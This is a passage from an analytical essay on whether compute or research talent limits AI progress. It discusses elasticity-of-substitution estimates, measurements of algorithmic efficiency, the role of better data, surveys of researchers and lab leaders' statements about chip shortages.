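Later spending data contradict the one-third ratio. By Denain and Wu's figures, the rest of research compute cost about nine times as much as final runs at OpenAI in 2024, seven times as much at Z.ai and more than three times as much at MiniMax. Cheryl Wu co-wrote both studies. Accounting may explain some of the gap, because the "training" in the press report probably included many runs that Denain and Wu count as experiments. They also measure dollars rather than FLOP, and experiments leave chips idle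 more often than final runs do. Neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap between a ratio of one-third and a ratio of nine.

The estimate is wrong if the ratio changed within a lab as prices changed, and no public series shows whether it did. If labs run more experiments when compute gets cheaper, as seems natural, the true σ is above the estimate. If final runs took up most of the cheaper compute, the true σ could be below it. An error in the ratio by the same factor every year would not affect the estimate, because it would only change the constant in the regression, and lasting differences between labs would not matter either.

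Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings "inconclusive", which seems right. σ probably lies between the estimate near 0 and the estimate of 2.58, but the data are insufficient to determine where.

### A tenfold lead in compute

Suppose country A has 10 units of compute and 1 unit of researchers, while country B has 1 unit of compute and 1.2 units of researchers, and that compute and researchers have equal weight in the production function (γ = 0.5). If σ is 1, A's research output is the square root of 10 × 1, or 3.16, and B's is the square root of 1 × 1.2, or 1.10, so A produces 2.9 times as much. If σ is 2.58, A produces 4.2 times as much, and if σ is 0.5, only 1.7 times. If σ is 0, they produce the same amount, because A's surplus compute and B's surplus researchers add nothing.

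On these numbers, a lead in compute is worth less the harder it is to replace one input with the other, although people usually cite poor substitution as a reason why compute decides. This result comes from the units. With equal weights, a country that has as many units of compute as of researchers is balanced, meaning that 1% more of either would help equally. B is close to balance, and A has far more chips than its researchers can use well.

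We could equally well choose the units so that A's mix is balanced, with 1 unit each of compute and researchers. B then has 0.1 units of compute and 1.2 of researchers. The ratios between the two countries are unchanged, but the results are very different.

| σ | A's output ÷ B's, if equal units mean B is nearly balanced | A's output ÷ B's, if equal units mean A is balanced |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
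| 1 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 10 |

If A is the balanced country, compute is decisive when researchers are a poor substitute for it, and at a σ of 0, B does research at a tenth of A's pace. So to tell which country is ahead, we need to know both σ and which country is short of which input.

If σ were 0.5 and A had the surplus of chips in the first version, a cost-minimising lab in A would spend only 9% of its research budget on compute. Anthropic spends more than half, and American labs keep buying compute. So for values of σ below 1, the version in which A is balanced looks more realistic for the United States. In that version B, which stands for China, is short of chips.

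If the American mix of compute and researchers is balanced, then with a seventh of the compute and 20% more researchers, China would improve its methods 57% as fast as the United States at an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, and 14% as fast at a σ of 0. Even at 2.58, its methods would fall about five months further behind each year without copying. The measured lag has grown much more slowly, so easy substitution alone can't explain China's record.

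### Borrowing a figure from manufacturing

Because direct estimates are poor, some analysts have looked to other industries. Epoch AI pointed to a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval, which estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites the 2021 published version for a range of 0.5 to 0.7, but cautions that the study concerns traditional capital rather than AI.

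Epoch AI argued that if σ were also 0.7 in AI research, AI systems could improve their own software, but without new chips their progress would stop accelerating before efficiency had improved tenfold. Tom Davidson quotes this argument and replies to it at length in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

Davidson first works out how restrictive such a value would be. He writes the exponent in the production function as ρ = (σ−1)/σ, which is negative when σ is below 1. With compute fixed at 1 and equal weights,

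F = [0.5 + 0.5 × L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards 0 as the number of researchers grows, and F cannot exceed 0.5^(1/ρ). At a ρ of −0.2, the limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so even an unlimited number of researchers, however brilliant, could speed up research at most 32-fold. At a ρ of −0.4, roughly the manufacturing value, the limit is about sixfold.

| σ | ρ | Limit with unlimited researchers | Gain from ten times as many researchers |
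|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | None | 3.2× |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024× | 3.0× |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32× | 2.8× |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | About 6× | 2.4× |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2× | 1.8× |

The gain from having ten times as many researchers varies much less with σ than the limit on what adding researchers can achieve. No country is likely to have ten times as many AI researchers as its main rival, so for human staff it makes only a moderate difference whether σ is 0.7 or 1. The dispute over σ matters much more if AI systems can supply research labour in vast quantities.

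Davidson thinks ρ in AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1, partly because studies over longer periods find higher values. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers can't do much with them at first, but over several years it can redesign its work around them. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this explains why σ looks close to 1 over the long run. AI labs may reorganise faster than factories, since they can change what a team works on without building anything.

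He also objects to extrapolating the manufacturing figure so far beyond the data. The ratio of labour to capital in the data behind such estimates typically varies by a factor of about two, but the estimates are being applied to changes of a thousandfold or more. This is a strong objection to any calculation about unlimited labour, but a weaker one to comparisons between countries, where the ratios differ by perhaps a factor of ten.

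Factories also have fewer ways to economise than AI labs. AI researchers can test an idea on a smaller model, stop a failing run early or rewrite code to run faster, while a washing-machine factory has no good equivalent of a small-scale experiment. There are also several routes to a better model, so a lab can choose the one that needs the least compute. The production function instead assumes that a shortage of one input holds back everything.

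Davidson replies that compute may be the wrong input to hold fixed. Labs need experiments, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a lab could run more of them on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, and that the compute they need grows as frontier models get larger. Davidson responds that final training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen. If such experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

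Denain and Wu's figures complicate this reply. In 2024 OpenAI spent enough on research compute outside its final training runs to repeat those runs nine times, or to pay for about 900 sets of runs a hundredth of the size. A leading lab may still have run plenty of large experiments while the rest of the world ran fewer, in which case steady progress would be compatible with the view that large experiments are essential.

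Davidson's claim that the implied limits are "implausibly low" is weaker. He and the AI researchers he has spoken to find it hard to believe that unlimited brilliant labour would speed up research less than tenfold, so he infers that ρ is above −0.3. But the dispute is over how much extra labour would help, and someone who believes that compute is the bottleneck will find a sixfold limit plausible, as Davidson acknowledges.

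The history of compute and staff growth is also an argument against low values of σ when the input is plain compute. The two inputs are symmetric in the production function, so unlimited chips with a fixed staff would run into the same limit as unlimited staff with fixed chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while staff at leading labs grew two- to threefold a year even during the recent boom. If σ were 0.5, labs would long ago have had more chips than their researchers could use, and would be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on chips. The argument doesn't apply when the input is frontier-scale experiments, because the compute they need grows with the models.

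A σ close to or somewhat below 1 therefore seems a reasonable guess for human researchers and plain compute. The manufacturing study adds little support for it, because its figure comes from a different activity and was used mainly because nobody had a better one.

### Better researchers and more researchers

All these estimates treat researchers as interchangeable, but a country's advantage could lie in having people who choose better experiments and so need less compute to learn the same thing. In a survey Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that a lab would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one rather than its typical one. Whitfill and Wu's model could represent this kind of improvement as a higher x, the factor for learning from small runs, but they hold x constant.

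*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this kind of skill directly. It set eight research tasks, such as choosing pretraining data, and gave each participant 40 hours on a single H100. Participants only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI model did all the coding, so differences in programming skill didn't affect the scores. The study then compared how much chip time two participants needed to reach the same score. If one needs 20 hours and the other needs 40, the first has a compute multiplier of 2.

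The benchmark was the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. The strongest participant, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 against it, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Better judgement than a good human expert's can thus be worth more than twice the compute, at least on these tasks. That would be a large advantage for a lab, but it falls well short of making up for a tenfold shortage of chips.

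The result may not carry over to frontier labs. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and clear scores, and a whole attempt used less chip time than DeepSeek's V3 cluster used in two minutes. The multiplier also measures time on one chip. Finishing in half the time is not the same as needing half as many chips, because a larger cluster lets a lab run more experiments at once but doesn't give it more rounds to learn from the results.

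A small test in the other direction gave more compute to a researcher of fixed ability. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) had an AI research agent, OpenAI's Codex, repeat eight projects on eight H100s instead of slower A6000 chips. An automated reviewer scored the resulting papers slightly lower, at 4.26 compared with 4.51 on the A6000s. The paper concludes that the agent was held back by its ability to design experiments rather than by compute. This is consistent with the idea that a weak researcher can't make use of extra compute. But the evidence is thin, because there were three trials per project and the paper finds the automated reviewer too generous. A capable human team might also have used the faster chips much better.

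### Measuring σ with an experiment or a survey

Cunningham and colleagues propose that labs randomly assign different amounts of staff and compute to their research teams. Estimating σ this way would require at least four groups: one with normal resources, one with more researchers, one with more compute and one with more of both. Random assignment would remove the main weakness of Whitfill and Wu's data, in which prices, staff, chips and ambitions all changed together.

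The lab should judge each team's methods on a model much larger than the ones the team experimented with, because small trials are enough in only one of the two versions of Whitfill and Wu's model. It should also let the experiment run for several months, so that teams with an unusual mix have time to reorganise. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that all this would be expensive, and suggest a cheaper version that uses AI labour instead of human labour.

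Some of the tools already exist. *RSIGym* (2026) describes a test environment in which an experimenter can change an AI research agent's total budget and keep everything else the same. That would show how results grow with total resources. To estimate σ, the experimenter would have to set separate budgets for labour and compute, because the agent otherwise decides how to divide the total.

The cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers and the same compute, with twice the compute and the same researchers, and with twice as much of both. Under the production function, σ is 1 if the product of the first two gains equals the third. If the product is smaller, researchers and compute are complements, and if it is larger, they are substitutes.

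Suppose a manager answers that progress would be 1.3 times as fast with twice the researchers, 1.4 times with twice the compute and 1.9 times with both. The product of the two separate gains is 1.82, slightly below 1.9, so the inputs are mild complements. The comparison still works if people duplicate each other's work, because duplication reduces all three gains consistently.

However, doubling is probably too small a change to ask about. With equal weights and no duplication, the gain from doubling both is 2, and the product of the separate gains would be 2.15 if σ were 2.58, 1.90 if it were 0.7 and 1.78 if it were 0.5. Few managers can guess such effects to within 5%. With a tenfold increase, the gain from both would be 10, and the product would be about 21, 6 or 3, respectively. Even rough answers could be enough to distinguish these cases, though managers would be guessing about conditions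 further from any they had worked in. A lab could check their guesses against its records of teams that gained or lost a large allocation of chips while their staff stayed the same.

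## How much of the progress in algorithms depends on compute

The case for researchers rests largely on algorithmic efficiency, which has risen very fast. If new models are better mainly because labs have found better methods, not because they train on more chips, the people who find those methods should matter most. But some of the most valuable methods give their full benefit only in large training runs, and labs needed a lot of compute to find others, so better methods are not due to talent alone.

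### Estimates from twofold to sixtyfold a year

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. According to Epoch AI, their method combines models' scores on a common scale with estimates of their training compute. A statistical analysis then divides the yearly improvement in frontier models between larger training runs and better "software", which includes data as well as algorithms.

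A later review by Epoch AI gives a best guess of about tenfold a year for progress in algorithms, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The error bars on the published estimates run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Some estimates track the smallest training run that reaches a fixed level of capability, but few models reach the same level with a known amount of compute, so a trend may rest on a handful of points. Some trends imply absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year. Other estimates fit an equation to capability, compute and date, and usually assume that all labs have equally good methods at any one time. Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the estimates of σ for AI labs, argued that because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than one well-known estimate.

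The forum post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives a much higher figure for catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a level that other models have already reached. For some ranges of ability, the same data give a 16- to 26-fold fall, and a participant in the discussion thinks the method overestimates catch-up progress.

The catch-up rate matters most to a country that is behind. A lab whose training runs stay at a tenth of the size of the one behind the leader's latest model could match that model after about 15 months if efficiency rises sixfold a year, 12 months if it rises tenfold and 7 months if it rises sixtyfold. The measured Chinese lag of three to ten months would require either a rate near the top of this range or training runs that are also growing.

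### Why Kaplan credits algorithms but wants chips

In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. He also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both claims can be true because labs use compute for the experiments that lead to better methods as well as for final training runs.

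His claim about algorithms concerns the final training run. A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency grows sixfold, efficiency accounts for 54% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Its share would be 42% if efficiency grew threefold and 60% if it grew tenfold. On these figures, algorithms don't contribute much more than compute, unless a lab's training runs have grown more slowly than average.

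Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), though a reply there points out that the claim covers only "most" of the models, so the largest may have used more. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors. This is a guess, since he can't see their data, and he has an interest in the answer.

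Kaplan also published Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Nearly all of that improvement must have come from what Anthropic did after pretraining.

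His claim about compute concerns research, where the quantities are far larger. Anthropic was using about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Even at a quarter of their rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, those chips could do 10^26 FLOP in about four days. Anthropic clearly didn't need that many for its final training runs. It used most of them to serve customers and run experiments, and its spending on compute is still growing fourfold a year. A lab can therefore get most of its progress from algorithms and still depend heavily on chips to discover them.

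### Removing inventions one at a time

If training efficiency rose tenfold a year, it would have increased a millionfold in the six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI finds this hard to believe, because the two designs don't look that different. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments meant to explain a similarly puzzling figure, the 22,000-fold rise in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024.

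Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older or simpler version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most of the newer components had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The reductions also overlapped. Multiplying them, including the one from the switch to the Transformer itself, gave a predicted gain of 21.7-fold, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Even with published estimates for techniques they hadn't tested, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain in small models.

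Gundlach and colleagues then compared designs at several sizes. Before the Transformer, many language models were LSTMs, which read a text in order and carry forward a running summary of it. A Transformer can look back at any earlier word directly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. When they removed the main improvements made to the Transformer since 2017, it also needed more compute, but by roughly the same factor at every size.

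A gain that grows in this way is called scale-dependent. It arises because the part of a model's error that training can remove falls as a power of compute, C, and falls faster for the Transformer:

LSTM error = a × C^(−α), Transformer error = b × C^(−β), with β larger than α.

If both models are to reach the same error, the Transformer needs less compute by a factor of

(a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β).

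The exponent on C is positive, so the saving increases with the size of the run. If the exponent were 0.25, for example, a lab with ten times the compute would get 1.8 times the saving from the same invention.

Gundlach and colleagues identified another gain that depends on scale, which comes from how developers divide a compute budget between a larger network and more text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute to enlarge the network. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found, in what is known as the Chinchilla paper, that the network and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Following the earlier advice wasted little compute at the sizes Kaplan's team had tested, but more as models grew.

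The gains below are extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as the typical training compute of a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Does it grow with compute? |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352× | Yes |
| From Kaplan's to Chinchilla's division of the budget | 3.7× | Yes |
| All other changes counted | 2.6× | No |
| Total | About 3,360× | Mostly |

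On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain. For a tiny training run of 10^16 FLOP, the whole gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would predict for chips over ten years. Everyone could read the paper that introduced the Transformer, but developers with large training runs gained far more from it.

It is also harder to divide the credit for progress between the Transformer and the growth in compute, because the extra compute would have achieved much less without the Transformer, whose advantage would have stayed small if training runs hadn't grown. Measured efficiency can rise even when nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of a "mixture of experts" Transformer, which uses only part of the network for each token, rises 63% a year relative to an LSTM simply because training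 runs keep growing, while it stays twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer.

The direction of the result is more convincing than its size. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated from runs below about 10^18 FLOP to 10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI extends the comparison to 10^23 FLOP and gets a gain of over 20,000-fold, so the total depends heavily on the slopes of the fitted lines. Few people have tried to scale up LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow their gap with transformers. Gundlach and colleagues' total is also 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate, and they suggest that better data, other inventions or errors in the slopes could explain the difference.

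The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues' work to argue that the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for most of the gains in the core learning algorithm. A reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, disputes this. It says that Muon, a newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters in training), gives about a twofold gain by itself. It also finds a gain of more than tenfold on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, without distillation or synthetic data, though this gain could still come partly from better selection of ordinary text.

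Scale-dependence matters less for estimates that compare each year's methods with the previous year's. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, the apparent gain is 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company would need to train a model with the 2026 methods on only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain is 2.5-fold, so most of the measured progress would remain at fixed compute. No lab has published this calculation, and the true correction could be much larger.

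### Better data

Some of the progress credited to algorithms comes from better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured the two effects separately by training models with old and new methods on old and new text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe and a public collection of text, then tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy tasks. With 10^19 FLOP, better data raised efficiency 12-fold over the period, and better model recipes raised it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

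In 2019 the standard public dataset was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 developers could start from scrapes of the whole internet and train a classifier to pick out the text most likely to improve a model. Filtering data this way takes skill, but a lab can test its methods on small models with little compute, so this work depends more on researchers than on chips. However, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Generating synthetic data also takes inference compute.

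Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. Much of that work kept large training runs from failing or running out of memory, which made more compute usable but didn't necessarily reduce the compute needed for a given result. Selecting data carefully may also matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poorer text. Their experiment leaves out reinforcement learning and anything labs keep secret. It suggests that data accounted for a large part of progress in pretraining, but doesn't measure that share at the frontier.

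### What labs can discover on small models

Researchers can test some advances on a few chips, but others look useless until tried at scale. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, tested several advances on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three, layer normalisation, rotary position embeddings and FlashAttention, together gave a gain of about 3.5-fold even at that size. None came from a lab with exceptional amounts of compute. Layer normalisation came from Toronto, rotary embeddings from a company in Shenzhen and FlashAttention largely from Stanford. Muon also began with experiments on small models before Moonshot adapted it for large ones.

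The value of multi-query attention, by contrast, became clear only as models grew. It saves memory, which was seldom a problem in 2019, when its inventor tested it mainly on small models. Josephson estimates that such compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain in efficiency, and argues that labs needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate them.

The 99% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all the compute-dependent advances Josephson found were the Transformer and its derivatives. The Transformer didn't take much compute to discover. Google's researchers trained the larger of their original models on eight chips in three and a half days. The Transformer's advantage over older designs grew with scale but was visible from the start, so less wealthy labs can sometimes find gains that depend on scale.

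The Chinchilla correction needed larger experiments. Kaplan's team went wrong partly because its models were too small, and DeepMind trained more than 400 models, some with billions of parameters, to work out the better rule. Training a reasoning model also requires a strong model to start from. Under GRPO, for instance, if all of a model's answers to a problem are wrong, every answer gets the same score and the model learns nothing from them. A lab therefore can't learn much about this kind of training until its models can solve some hard problems.

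Reasoning models also shift some of the compute from training to use. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes the method as using more compute to improve performance each time the model does a task. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning improves performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but with much higher inference costs. A country short of chips would therefore save less compute than the training figures imply.

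Google and OpenAI, which first developed these advances, had plenty of both chips and researchers, so it's impossible to tell from their record which mattered more. DeepSeek had less compute but still invented important methods for saving memory and simplifying reinforcement learning. Josephson counts DeepSeek's most useful methods as compute-dependent because they work best in large models. Labs with medium-sized clusters are therefore in a reasonable position to improve algorithms. Josephson thinks experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s are probably enough to spot promising ideas, and Mistral has far more chips than that.

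*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year, while the world's AI compute grew 3.3-fold per year. A country that keeps a constant share of the world's chips could therefore do more of this work over time. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to have a dramatic effect on innovation. But counting innovations gives the Transformer the same weight as a minor improvement, and a country could make many small advances while missing the rare large ones.

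### Compute and staff grew together

Labs have rarely gained chips without also gaining researchers, or the reverse, so it is hard to divide the credit for algorithmic progress between the two. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and its annual rate of spending was about 90 times as high by the third quarter of 2026, as You reports. Leading labs have also expanded their staff two- to threefold a year during the boom.

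Suppose that algorithmic efficiency is proportional to compute^a × staff^b, and that compute grows fourfold a year, staff 2.5-fold and efficiency sixfold. Very different values of a and b fit equally well:

- 4^1.29 ≈ 6, with all the credit going to compute
- 2.5^1.96 ≈ 6, with all the credit going to staff
- (4 × 2.5)^0.78 ≈ 6, with equal exponents for both

Another ten years of data wouldn't separate the effect of compute on algorithmic progress from that of researchers if both kept growing at their current rates. Anyone who credits the progress entirely to researchers, or entirely to chips, is relying on something other than this data.

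Compute and research labour rise together because investors' money pays for both. Tadepalli also points out that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more chips for testing their ideas. Accounting for this link can greatly change how much progress is credited to each. The evaluation group METR estimated that AI tools caused 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. When Tadepalli allows for research compute growing in step with the tools' effect, the tools' share falls below half. Better access to labs doesn't necessarily solve the problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential evidence from inside the company, but much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

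OpenAI's recent pretraining history may be close to a natural experiment. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed how well 13 OpenAI models predict text from the company's own code. The models' loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen about seven times as fast. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied the research accumulated in that time to much larger runs.

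If that is right, OpenAI's researchers kept finding better methods, but the methods showed their full value only when the company could use more compute. A shortage of talent may have caused the delay, though, because in gw's account OpenAI lacked a solution to its pretraining problems rather than chips. The faster fall in loss may also overstate the change, since Radar Digital reports that measures of the models' capabilities didn't accelerate as much.

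## What researchers and lab heads say limits them

Researchers may know whether they run short of chips or talent first, even though labs' records can't show which mattered more. In a large 2022 survey, American AI researchers ranked talent above compute as a constraint. Leaders of Chinese labs have more often complained about chips.

### CSET's survey of 2022

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected email addresses for 27,172 people at American institutions who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021. Most such authors are academics, so CSET added 3,894 people with technical AI jobs in industry, found through LinkedIn. It sent the main survey in June 2022.

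Two publications draw on the survey, according to CSET's online archive of its materials, *Compute Survey 2022*, but they give different numbers of respondents. *The Main Resource is the Human* (CSET, 2023) reports "more than four hundred", while *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 500. The lower figure matches the 410 people who finished the questionnaire, and the higher one also includes 123 people who answered only part of it. Even the higher total is under 2% of the addresses CSET collected, so people with strong views on the subject may be overrepresented. Of those who finished, 67% worked in academia and 29% in industry.

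When CSET asked respondents about the project from the past five years that had contributed most to their field, 90% said specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their current project's budget doubled, 52% said they would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, about a fifth would first buy compute, and a similar share would first collect or clean data.

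Respondents said that over the past two years they had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute. Still, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they didn't have enough compute, though 43% had never rejected one for that reason.

A further question asked what had driven AI progress over the past decade and what would drive it over the next.

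| Factor | Strongly agree for the past decade | Strongly agree for the next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers in the field | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

Nearly all respondents thought skill had mattered to their own work, but few gave much credit to the number of researchers. The survey is therefore better evidence that researchers' skill matters than that their number does.

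The expected shift from compute to algorithms may partly be wishful thinking. CSET's report, as quoted by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, warns that researchers tend to find progress from brute-force computing less interesting than progress that needs their own creativity. The 90% figure has a similar weakness, since few people would say their skills hardly mattered to their best project. The question behind it also covers only projects that went ahead, so it misses any that a shortage of chips ruled out from the start.

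Heavy users of compute worried more than other respondents about having enough in future, chose it more often as their top budget priority and changed their plans more often for lack of it. Academics who used a lot of compute were the most worried. Gelles and Kinoshita suggest in AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024) that academics with little compute have already settled into subfields and projects that don't need much. People who have adapted in this way may report no shortage even if ten times as many chips would have let them do better work.

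### Why the survey says little about frontier labs

The survey ended about four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and even its heavy users of computing power used little by the standards of a frontier lab. When Gelles and colleagues compared levels of concern, their top group started at just over 50,000 GPU-hours for a respondent's largest project, which is less than 2% of what DeepSeek later reported for V3.

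Most respondents also worked on other kinds of AI. Micah Musser, the lead author of CSET's report, pointed out in The Hill's *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT* that language models made up about 75% of the latest "notable" models with known training compute, but that far fewer than three-quarters of AI researchers worked on them. He concluded that policy should serve the whole field, not just a few unusual models. Those few models, though, are the ones that matter for national standing. Gelles and colleagues accept that compute constrains progress on large general-purpose models, and say this affects a small minority of researchers.

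The answers about a doubled budget are also hard to apply to frontier labs because 82% of the academics used hardware on their own premises. That hardware had often already been paid for, so it made sense to spend new money on people. Frontier labs that have to buy or rent every chip spend more on research compute than on staff.

When CSET asked what the government should provide, compute did better. Grants came first with 325 votes, while compute received 268 and technical staff 148. Gelles and colleagues suspect that researchers simply prefer flexible help, since they can use chips for any computation but might not want staff they hadn't picked.

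No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked frontier researchers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff or twice the chips. Gelles and colleagues report that most of the experts in a 2019 survey by Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee expected unlimited compute to speed up progress by at least 50%, but the survey had no matching question about talent.

### Interviews about a lab with 900 times the labour

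Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewees imagined that 30 AI copies had replaced each person at their company, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast. In this scenario, the company would have 900 times as much research labour. Its compute for experiments and training would keep growing at the recent rate, and it would have extra chips to run the copies.

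Most of the five interviewees expected the time needed to run experiments to become the main bottleneck. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so more labour wouldn't speed things up enormously. But one thought fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular task, was limited more by talent than by compute.

| Researcher | Years of normal progress → time needed with the copies | Implied speed-up |
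|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 → 2; 10 → 4–5; 30 → 10 | 1.5 to 3 times |
| 2 | 5 → 1.5 | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 → 3 | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 → 0.3; 10 → 3–4 | 10 times at first, about 3 times over the longer period |
| 5 | 3 → 1; 10 → 1–2 | 3 times at first, 5 to 10 times over the longer period |

Forethought summarises these answers as a pace 2 to 20 times faster, though the lowest answer is 1.5. The researchers disagreed most about how much compute good judgement can save. One thought that dividing people and chips better among projects would speed up a project by 5%, while another guessed 10- to 100-fold. Some also doubted that many small experiments could replace large ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) still treats that question as unsettled.

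The guessed speedups of 2 to 20 times correspond roughly to an elasticity of substitution (σ) between 0.5 and a little over 0.9. In the equal-weights production function with compute held fixed, 900 times the labour would make research 30 times as fast if σ were 1, about 10 times at 0.83, 5 times at 0.71 and twice at 0.5. The true σ may be higher, because some AI progress comes from growth in compute, which the copies wouldn't speed up.

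Forethought's five interviews are weak support for the view that compute is the bottleneck now. Any lab that suddenly got 900 times the labour would run short of something else, most obviously chips. Forethought also found the interviewees through its own professional networks, and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (March 2026) covers 16 interviews in which possible constraints on autonomous AI research came up. Participants mentioned compute in 11 of them and data in five. Many participants also expected AI systems to find it harder to come up with research ideas than to carry them out. Two thought the difficulty lay in telling good ideas from bad ones, which would leave good judgement scarce as well as chips.

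### Liang Wenfeng on chips and money

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made the best-known complaint about chips in a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. When asked about plans to raise money, he replied that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". DeepSeek's parent hedge fund was paying for everything and Liang wasn't looking for investors, so he had no fundraising motive for saying this.

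Besides chips, Liang said, Chinese companies lacked the confidence to innovate and the knowledge of how to organise talented people. He estimated that the best Chinese labs needed twice as much compute as the world's best because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently, making four times as much in total. More chips could offset this gap, but researchers would have to improve the methods to close it.

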